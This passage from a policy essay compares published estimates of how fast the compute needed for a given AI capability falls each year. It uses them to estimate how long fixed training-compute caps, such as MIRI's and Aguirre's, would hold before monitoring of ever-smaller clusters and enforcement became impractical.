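*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability and arrives at a rate close to the old one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a software task that an agent succeeds on in 50% of attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

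Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to see how much compute alone lengthens the horizon. In their theory, the rest of the growth comes from better algorithms. They estimate that algorithms improve by about 3.5× a year, and Epoch AI gives the interval as 2× to 40×. Like the main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, this one depends on a few model families. One of them, Llama 3.1, also produced the 20× figure there, so the two studies disagree despite sharing a model family and are not fully independent.

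*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a much larger sample of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, all with scores on MMLU-Pro, a successor to the MMLU exam. Its regression separated the effects of compute, release date and developer. It found that improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given capability by 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or 3× to 4× a year.

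They got much larger figures when they looked for the smallest model that could reach a fixed, fairly low score. The compute needed fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers were included. Spread over two years, those drops would be about 7× and 90× a year.

The same study may explain Scher's high rates. After adjusting for release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times more out of its compute than one at the 10th. A regression follows the typical model, whereas a line through record holders follows the most efficient ones. With so much variation, the record for least compute can keep falling just because developers release more models, even if the typical model isn't improving as fast.

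The most recent estimate is lower than most of the others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pooled four earlier estimates and got about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli was studying whether AI could accelerate its own development, which depends partly on how much compute finished models need to run. The main input is therefore the fall in inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, about 3.2× a year. Although the other three inputs concern training, this reliance on inference makes the pooled figure less relevant to a cap on training than it first appears.

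In the Epoch AI essay, written earlier in 2026, Ho weighs many of these studies and guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The guess covers all training compute, including post-training, which the published estimates capture poorly because developers rarely say how much they use. Post-training could be important, since the essay lists a separate estimate that early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of about 10× on science and mathematics tests.

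Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess could change from one day to the next. Still, several methods with different weaknesses, along with the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, suggest that the compute needed falls severalfold each year. A best guess of 10× a year seems reasonable, but anyone using it to set a cap should give the interval as much weight. A tenfold safety margin would last more than three years at 2× a year and about seven months at 50×.

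*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the range of estimates as 3× to 60×. The table shows where the figures come from. Some of its intervals describe statistical error or personal uncertainty, while others only show how much results varied within a study.

| Source | Data | Method | Fall per year | Interval or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
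| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | Statistical model | 2.5× | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with dates, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index, k from 12 Llama models | Rise in b at the frontier | 6× | 1×–50× across Llama generations |
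| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Same index | Regression | 20× | 7×–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Same index | Direct comparison | 10× (median) | 2×–400× across ten bands |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, two model families | Growth that compute doesn't explain | 3.5× | 2×–40× (95%) |
| Scher, MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | Lines through record-low budgets | 16× (median), about 60× (weighted mean) | 2×–30,000× across 12 levels |
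| Scher, MIRI | The above and earlier studies | Personal judgment | 20× | 2×–200× (80%) |
| Ho, Epoch AI | Earlier studies | Personal judgment, including post-training | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | Regression, shared progress only | 3×–4× | – |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates | Pooling, mainly inference | 2.5× | 1.5×–7.5× |

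## What do these estimates measure, and which one matters for a cap?

Most published estimates measure catch-up progress toward capabilities that already exist. A cap meant to prevent superintelligence depends more on frontier progress, which is how much software improvements raise the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Researchers have measured frontier progress much less, but several of their results suggest it is slower than catch-up progress.

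### Catching up and moving ahead

Which rate matters depends on whether a model already has the dangerous capability. If a model trained above the cap has it, catch-up progress determines when someone can reproduce it with a training run under the cap. If no model has it, frontier progress determines when it first becomes possible under the cap.

The height of the cap therefore matters. A developer training just below Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would have been at the frontier in early 2025. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, legal models would first have to catch up with older, larger ones before reaching new capabilities. MIRI considered the leading models of 2025 tolerable, so it has to worry only about the new capabilities.

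If better software saves the same share of compute at every scale, the two rates are the same. They differ if a technique helps developers copy a strong model but not surpass it, or if it helps large runs more than small ones.

Mertens and colleagues found signs of such a difference. Progress at the frontier came mostly from compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared software improvements contributed a factor of 7.5. Software mattered most for reproducing modest capabilities that the leading models had already surpassed.

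Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stayed constant, they estimate that software improvements would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A 0.55-unit improvement would then take about two years instead of one, or more than five years at the low end of the range.

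Their catch-up rate also depends on which models they treat as the frontier. Using the most capable models at each date gives 6× a year, their main result. Using the models with the best algorithms and data for their compute gives about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. The second estimate is probably more relevant to a cap, because under a cap a company with mediocre methods can no longer lead by using more compute, so the most efficient developer determines what is possible.

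All these figures assume that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test. For image classifiers, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the measured pace varies about tenfold depending on whether researchers choose an easy or a difficult target. Early networks might need almost unlimited compute to match the best later ones, so a difficult target makes software look far more important. Fitting a statistical model avoids choosing a target, but Ho (2024) points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that this effectively averages over all of them. Setting a cap requires the rate at one particular amount of compute rather than an average.

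### Gains that grow with compute

The 2024 study of 231 language models implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. To find out where those gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with old and new methods (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

In one set of experiments, researchers took a modern network with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its newer components with older ones. Most replacements made little difference. Newer schedules for how quickly a model adjusts its parameters saved less than 5% of the compute, and even the most useful changes each improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Reversing four of the changes together made the network only 1.3 times less efficient, rather than the 3.4 times expected from multiplying their separate gains, probably because the old components worked better with each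 other than with new ones. Multiplying the gains that researchers report for individual techniques therefore exaggerates the total.

The switch from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to transformers behaved very differently, with an efficiency gain that grew with training compute. LSTMs read one word after another, while transformers, introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all current language models, process all the words of a training passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at many sizes, using between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP per run. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

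The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows because its loss falls faster as compute increases. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss can't fall below a certain floor. According to the fitted curves, ten times more compute closes about 19% of the remaining distance to that floor for a transformer and about 14% for an LSTM. This difference compounds with every further tenfold increase in compute.

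Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they took as the compute frontier for 2025. There, modern methods come out more than 20,000 times as efficient as an LSTM. Two scale-dependent innovations account for 91% of this gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply:

- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes 846×.
- A correction in 2022 contributes nearly 10×. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, until a team at DeepMind showed that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. The mistake cost little in small runs and much more in large ones.

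Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues included adds a factor of about 2.5.

### When compute stops growing

If most of the gain came from using a few techniques at ever larger scales, much of it should stop when compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new inventions. The transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, entirely because compute grows, while their advantage over a plainer transformer stays at 2×.

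*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the AI research group Forethought, applies this finding to training caps. If training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have improved 155× instead of 21,400×, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155× comes from the move to transformers, which can happen only once. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than estimates of 3× efficiency growth a year suggest.

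Developers training at 10^24 FLOP already benefit from transformers and the 2022 correction. Getting more out of either would take larger runs, which MIRI's cap would forbid. Only new techniques, or existing ones that developers aren't yet using well at that size, could make a legal run more capable.

This argument is plausible, but the numbers behind it are weak. The largest experiments used 100,000 times less compute than the runs they are supposed to explain. The gap is even wider for the LSTM experiments, which Epoch AI notes stayed below 10^17 FLOP. Nobody knows how well an LSTM would perform with 10^23 FLOP, and few researchers have studied how best to scale one.

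Small errors in the slopes also change the estimate a lot. A revised version of the paper estimates a total gain of 3,360× at 2023 compute levels. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the estimate would be 485× or 35,860×, respectively, even with the curves still matching the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. But the same two innovations account for most of the progress in all these variations.

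Larger models provide better evidence that progress continues at fixed compute. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are both transformers with about the same training compute, so scale can't explain why the newer one is so much better. The 2022 correction explains some of the difference, since GPT-3 came out before it. If the correction accounted for a tenfold gain at GPT-3's size, Epoch AI's estimate from this pair of 2× to 5× a year falls to roughly 1.3× to 3× for everything else. Even that slower rate would weaken a fixed cap every year.

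Forethought also gives a reason to expect more gains under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant 2× improvement. Later studies estimated gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP, and in both cases the gain grew with compute. These estimates differ in size, but both are for amounts of compute well below MIRI's cap.

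It is also unclear whether the same pattern applies outside pre-training. Rewarding a model for correct answers can teach it to reason only if it sometimes gets the answer right, so this training probably works badly below some model size. Forethought considers the evidence for scale dependence here suggestive at best, and gpt-oss-20b, which is below MIRI's cap, already reasons well enough to benefit from such training.

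### How much of it is data?

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. The two models have nearly identical designs, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and includes a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. AI companies also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two of the main suppliers at around $1 billion each.

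Millidge admits to arguing mainly from experience and proposes testing the argument by training old and new designs on both old and new data, always with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

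Changing the recipe and the data together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, compared with about 44× if the two separate gains are multiplied. Even so, Patel and Han found that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so newer data helped both old and new recipes. A model that adds one effect for the recipe and another for the data explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

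A rate of 1.57× is well below most estimates from published models, partly because these experiments include no post-training, expert-written data or synthetic data. The models are also tiny, and Patel and Han suspect that careful text selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. If so, the gain from selection shrinks as compute grows, whereas the transformer's advantage increases. A low cap would then preserve more of the benefit from selecting data than a high one. But most of the datasets they tested are drawn from the same web archive, and the gains from selecting from it more carefully are limited.

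Whether a legal run improves because of its algorithm or its data makes no difference to a cap at first, but it could matter for frontier progress. Millidge thinks that teaching models each skill through expert examples is slow and expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. By that argument, data progress is better at spreading abilities that people already have than at creating new ones. However, some training data doesn't come from people. A reader of a related post gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Its algorithm generated its data, which wasn't limited to human-level play.

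### Tenfold since 2018

That post is Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes, who studies AI safety and has no experience training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training about 10× more efficient, or only about 30% a year. This excludes gains from the transformer itself and from getting its settings right. The estimate combines about 3× from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5× from five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and a guess of 2× for techniques they left out.

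Byrnes puts better data in a separate category, along with engineering that makes better use of chips. The engineering saves money without reducing the number of operations. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' rated speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may record a 1.5× improvement, although the company uses its chips no better than it did before the purchase. Byrnes suspects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counted work like this when he guessed that efficiency improves by about 4× a year. A compute cap counts operations, so this engineering would not let a developer do more under it.

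Training costs can fall faster than the number of operations needed. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Nanochat, a recent open-source project, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this drop could combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from engineering, 5× from algorithms and 8× from data. Only the last two reduce the operations needed. On that split, operations fell by 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year, while the cost fell by about 2.5× a year. The split is a guess, and Byrnes calls it a quick sanity check.

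Other readers thought Byrnes's estimate was too low. One listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) that may be worth 2× by itself. A coauthor of the paper replied that the study covers progress only up to the first half of 2023. After the comments, Byrnes raised the estimate from 3×–5× to 10×.

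Another reader objected to leaving reasoning training out of the efficiency figure, because reasoning training lets a small model do things that used to require a much larger one. The reader is right when it comes to a cap, which has to deal with everything a legal run can produce. The tenfold figure therefore covers only part of the problem.

### Better laboratories and bigger runs

Estimates from published models have another weakness, which Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, using the 2024 language-model study. That study assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, but some have much better software than others. Mertens and colleagues found that developers differed by up to 61× in the compute they needed for the same capability.

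These differences do more than add noise, because they are related to how much compute and data each developer uses. Developers choose those amounts after seeing how well their methods work. Those with the best methods may also have the most data, or they may use less because they can outperform others without it. In either case, the calculation mixes the quality of a developer's methods with the effect of the size of its runs.

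For data, the study calculates its rate by dividing two estimates:

rate of progress = yearly improvement / benefit of more data

The 2024 study estimates the second quantity, β in its scaling law, at about 0.04. Experiments that change the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. The study divides by β to get its rate, so if the experiments are right, that rate is about nine times too high.

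The factor of nine divides the exponent, not the 2.7× itself. If the whole estimate were wrong by that factor, the compute needed would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, a fall of only about 1.1× a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. The original study attributed the gap to the size of the models in its data.

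The error could also go the other way. Whitfill simulated data in which efficiency improved by 45% a year. The method gave 16.5% if better developers tended to use more data, and 93% if they tended to use less. Whitfill recommends experiments, because researchers can then choose each run's methods and compute. Patel and Han ran such experiments and found a low rate, but at scales where some important techniques may barely help.

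### Charging for the teacher

With distillation, the measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on whether the teacher model's training compute is counted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% of the compute to train. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold if only DistilBERT's training is counted, but there is no gain if the teacher's training is included, because the total is then about 103% of the teacher's compute.

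Suppose a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. Two years from now, a developer with better methods reaches the same capability with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, then distills the result into a student with another 2.5 × 10^23. The student is just as capable as today's model, and the rate of progress depends on who pays for the teacher:

| What counts toward the student | Total FLOP | Gain over two years | Gain per year |
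|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 2.5 × 10^23 | 40× | 6.3× |
| The student's training and a tenth of the teacher's, shared with nine other students | 4.5 × 10^23 | 22× | 4.7× |
| The student's training and all of the teacher's | 2.25 × 10^24 | 4.4× | 2.1× |

Aguirre's compute causal graph applies the last rule, so a cap based on it would weaken at the slower rate. MIRI's agreement counts only the student's compute, so its cap would weaken at the faster rate. MIRI's median estimate of 16× a year includes distilled models. Ho and colleagues left out the ones they could identify, because they wanted the relationship between capability and the compute used in the final training run. Their estimate of 6× or 9× a year is therefore a better starting point for Aguirre's plan.

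The studies also used different tests and methods, so the gap between those estimates doesn't measure the effect of distillation alone. Epoch AI notes that some studies find very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models. Companies don't always reveal which models they distilled. For example, Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

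Distillation also affects frontier progress differently under the two plans. If nobody has trained a model above the cap, every teacher is a legal model, and copying it doesn't raise the best capability available. Under MIRI's cap, stronger models would already exist and remain in use. Unless inspectors refused the run, a legal student could learn from one of them and become better than anything developers could train from scratch with 10^24 FLOP. This could help developers reach the level of the existing models quickly, but it would help them much less to go further.

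### Tests, post-training and longer reasoning

Shah's objection that developers tune their models to popular tests applies most to abilities that the tests don't cover. Epoch AI thinks this justifies only slightly more skepticism, because some of what models learn carries over to other tasks. The objection could matter more for superintelligence, because a method that halves the compute needed for a known exam may do nothing for original research, though developers who want AI to do research will write training tasks for that too.

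Missing data on post-training distorts the estimated rate in both directions. If a company uses 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and the same again for post-training, but outsiders know only the first figure, the model looks twice as efficient as it is. A cap that counts all training would then weaken more slowly than the published trend suggests. But studies that cover only pre-training also miss post-training improvements, which makes the rate look too low. Epoch AI lists earlier estimates of 5× to 30× for individual post-training techniques. The only published yearly rate it knows of is an informal, unexplained 3× from Anthropic. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would block any gain that requires more compute than that.

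Longer reasoning raises a model's scores without adding to its training compute. An economist might want to subtract this effect from the measured gain. Someone setting a cap on training alone should leave it in, because the cap would not limit how long the finished model can reason.

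## How long would a fixed cap hold?

If training a dangerous system today would take 1,000 times more compute than the cap allows, a fixed cap would probably prevent its training for between two and six years. That time depends on how fast efficiency improves, which researchers have measured poorly, and on how much compute the system would take today, which nobody knows.

### Years per factor of ten

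If efficiency grows by a factor g every year, a capability that takes R FLOP today will take R / g^t after t years. It fits under a cap of C once that equals C, which means g^t = R/C. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

The table applies this to three rates from the range of published estimates.

| How far the capability is above the cap (R/C) | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
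| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 100,000 | 10.5 years | 5.0 years | 3.8 years |

Each tenfold reduction in a cap makes it last longer by the same amount of time, so even a very cautious cap doesn't last very long. MIRI's cap is 1,000 times lower than Aguirre's, and if algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, it would last three years longer.

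A fixed cap permits more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, then after five years a training run at a cap of 10^27 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP today. At 10× a year, it would achieve what takes 10^32 FLOP today, which is 100,000 times the nominal limit.

The 20× rate is Scher's estimate of catch-up progress, so it applies best to a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress seems to be slower, so the 20× column probably understates how long a cap would hold against a capability that no model has yet.

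R is a bigger problem. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recalls that when the researcher Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast the arrival of human-level AI, there was no obvious way to know how much compute it would take. Cotra picked five intuitively appealing guesses, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. Nobody has found a much better method since. If R is a tenth of the expected value, the cap fails about two years early with algorithmic efficiency growing 3× a year, one year early at 10×, and nine months early at 20×.

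Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and R could be anything from 10^26 to 10^30. The cap would then last 4 to 13 years if algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year, or 2 to 6 years if it grew 10× a year. Today's methods might also never produce superintelligence, however much compute a developer used. In that case R is infinite and the formula gives no date, because the date depends on when someone has the missing idea.

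### The shrinking cluster

The calculation so far assumes that everyone obeys the cap. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI describes a second way the cap could fail. As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, someone could train one in secret with fewer chips. Governments could respond to the first problem by lowering the cap, but to deal with the second they would also have to find and monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

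MIRI's draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. An H100 is rated at 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, or 1/5,000 of Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. The next table shows how long algorithms would have to keep improving before a year of computing on various hardware could match a 10^27 FLOP run that uses today's methods. It assumes that a good home computer is a tenth as fast as an H100.

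| Hardware | FLOP in a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 × 10^23 | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |
| One H100 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 10.3 years | 4.9 years | 3.8 years |
| Home computer | 1.3 × 10^21 | 12.4 years | 5.9 years | 4.5 years |

These dates could be somewhat late. Scher and colleagues assume that a determined operator would use faster 8-bit arithmetic and keep the chips 50% busy, which gives about 2.5 times as much computation. That brings the dates forward by about ten months at 3× a year and five months at 10×.

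The permitted cluster would have to shrink as fast as the compute needed for a given capability, or secret runs would become more capable. If that compute fell 3× a year, the limit would go from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. At 10× a year, it would take just over a year. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either cover a lot of hardware from the beginning or expand over time.

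Secret developers could also combine clusters. Five groups of 16 H100s, working together over the internet, could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP within a year. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that such training creates, but admits that a competent adversary might hide that traffic.

Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if progress continues until one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary people's computers, and say that such monitoring would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Governments would then have to give up on compute limits or adopt surveillance that few people would tolerate today.

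Home computers are also getting faster, which the table doesn't account for. MIRI's rule measures clusters in H100-equivalents, so better chips don't increase the computing power it leaves unmonitored, but nobody measures laptops this way. If consumer hardware improves at the pace of Moore's law, about 32-fold in a decade, the home computer's figure at 3× a year falls from 12.4 years to 9.4. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that MacBooks are already powerful enough to run many advanced models. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, but someone who obtains a dangerous model that others have trained only needs to run it.

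There is good reason to doubt that these trends extend to small hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of around 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues warn against assuming that modern techniques could make an extremely small model match a much larger one. Their trend implies an efficiency gain of 22,000×, but they never observed this directly.

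This objection is stronger for a home computer than for 16 H100s. A year on those 16 chips provides about two-thirds of GPT-3's training compute, which is not small by the standards of these experiments. gpt-oss-20b already shows how much more that amount can achieve than it did in 2020. A home computer would provide less than a hundredth as much compute and have too little memory for a large model. The last row of the table is therefore the least reliable, and the true dates could be much later.

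Enforcement technology may not arrive in time to help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for chips that count their own operations and could stop at a legal limit. One estimate it cites is 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before such chips are common enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. If algorithms become 10× more efficient each year, then in less than four years 16 older H100s without counters would be able to match a training run that takes 10^27 operations today.

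Governments may not notice when they have run out of time, either. Barnett argues that the "points of no return" can't be seen in advance, because nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before training it, or how many untracked chips are too many. Barnett also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Once researchers know a better algorithm, a government can't take that knowledge away, though it can repair a broken monitoring system.

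The model itself would be just as hard to get rid of. A frontier model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few can run it, and the files for the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted them all. A single failure of the cap may therefore be permanent, so it makes more sense to plan around the early end of these estimates than the middle.

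### Jumps and slowdowns

Much algorithmic progress may come in jumps, rather than at the steady rate the formula assumes. Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At 3× a year, that equals nearly two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77× at 2017 compute levels, which would equal about four years.

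The average rate already includes the transformer, but a jump like this comes without warning. Regulators who leave a tenfold margin below the level they consider dangerous would expect it to last just over two years at 3× a year, so they might plan a review after one. If someone then discovers a technique that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, the rest of the margin will last less than four months.

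Regulators might also fail to recognize the discovery. Gundlach and colleagues note that a technique whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in small experiments. A test at 10^18 FLOP could make it seem minor even if it were transformative at 10^24. Developers may overlook the technique for the same reason, which would help regulators.

Ho and colleagues checked whether the pace of progress changed by comparing the periods before and after various years. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017, but they found little difference around the other years, and they had too little data to detect anything but a large change. Gundlach and colleagues think the record fits long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. If they are right, a cap could hold for years longer than the formula predicts and then fail within months.

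Progress can also slow down. Ho and colleagues give the example of linear programming, a standard mathematical method for problems such as scheduling. Better algorithms made one leading program more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7× a year, which is also Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models. Between about 2001 and 2020, by a different comparison, the gain from algorithms was only ninefold, or about 12% a year. Someone extrapolating the earlier rate in 1995 would have been wrong by many orders of magnitude. A study of more than 100 families of algorithms also found that many had stagnated while others improved enormously.

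The main reason to expect the opposite in AI is that AI could take over the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* observes that finding better algorithms is ordinary research and engineering, which AI may be able to automate relatively early, and that developers can use an improvement in their next training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software could plausibly improve faster and faster even with a fixed amount of hardware.

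A modest acceleration in efficiency gains would considerably shorten the time a cap holds. If efficiency tripled in the first year, and the yearly factor then doubled every year to 6, 12 and 24, a capability that needs 1,000 times the capped compute would come within reach after 3.5 years, instead of 6.3 years with steady tripling. A limit on training would not stop existing models from doing research on efficiency, since running them isn't training.

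Scher and colleagues also worry about methods outside deep learning, the family of techniques behind all the models discussed so far. They expect alternatives to need far less compute, and concede that their agreement would not hold if one succeeded. People usually cite the human brain as evidence that such a method could exist.

### One human lifetime

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain, given the right software. The main calculation starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each cell fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less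 than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

If a person's brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years (about a billion seconds) while growing up and learning a profession. MIRI's cap is also 10^24 FLOP, and Aguirre's is a thousand times higher. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, a developer could legally train one with human abilities under either plan. The 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in five years, and a single H100 at its rated speed could run it.

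Every step of this estimate is open to challenge. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s becomes 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime, while 10^21 FLOP/s would give 10^30 FLOP. Carlsmith stresses that the neuroscience is far from settled. The estimate could also be too high, because it is of how much compute would be enough, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that that many bricks are enough but not how few an engineer could use.

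A deeper objection is that counting only one lifetime leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. Defenders of the benchmark reply that a person can't inherit much knowledge, because the human genome is tiny compared with a modern AI model and only a small part of it concerns the brain. This is a good reason to think that most of what an adult knows comes from experience. But a learning algorithm can be short and still very hard to find, so the genome's size is little help in estimating how long researchers would need to discover one as good as the brain's.

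Existing models suggest that they hadn't discovered it by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, its reasoning version DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-120b each took between 3 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or three to five human lifetimes by this measure. They know far more facts than any person and can answer difficult science questions. But they needed trillions of words of text, whereas a person learns to speak and reason from less than a billion.

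If algorithmic efficiency has grown by 3× to 10× a year since August 2025, a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 should achieve as much as a run of between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP did then. We can't use the strongest current models to judge how close that comes to human learning, because their developers rarely say how much compute they used.

### Is there a floor?

If training a dangerous system required some minimum amount of compute, a cap below that minimum would never need to change. For example, if no algorithm could produce a dangerous system with less than 10^24 FLOP, a limit of 10^23 FLOP would hold forever, provided governments could enforce it.

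Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) concludes that AI training could become more efficient than human learning. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be much better, and the brain evolved under limits on energy and size that don't apply to a data center. The note estimates that these factors leave room for training to become 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than a human lifetime of learning. It adds a factor of 10^5 for the efficiency gap between GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, and a human. This gives a total range of 10^9 to 10^15, and the note takes the middle, about 10^12. An improvement that large would take about 25 years at 3× a year, or 12 years at 10× a year.

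Forethought calls this a rough note, and the factor of 10^5 is particularly weak. It rests on the assumptions that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, extrapolating from earlier GPT models, and that each of its operations would be as useful as one of the brain's. The comparison with the brain matters more for how long a cap would hold. Taken literally, a 10^4-fold improvement would reduce the compute needed for human-level learning to 10^20 FLOP, or about a month on the home computer in the table.

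A 10^10-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency would bring the required training compute down to 10^14 FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with four million parameters on four million tokens, the length of 30 or 40 books. So little text is unlikely to contain what an educated adult knows, whatever the algorithm. The largest efficiency gains may be available only to larger systems, where they would raise ability beyond the human level instead of reducing the compute needed to reach it.

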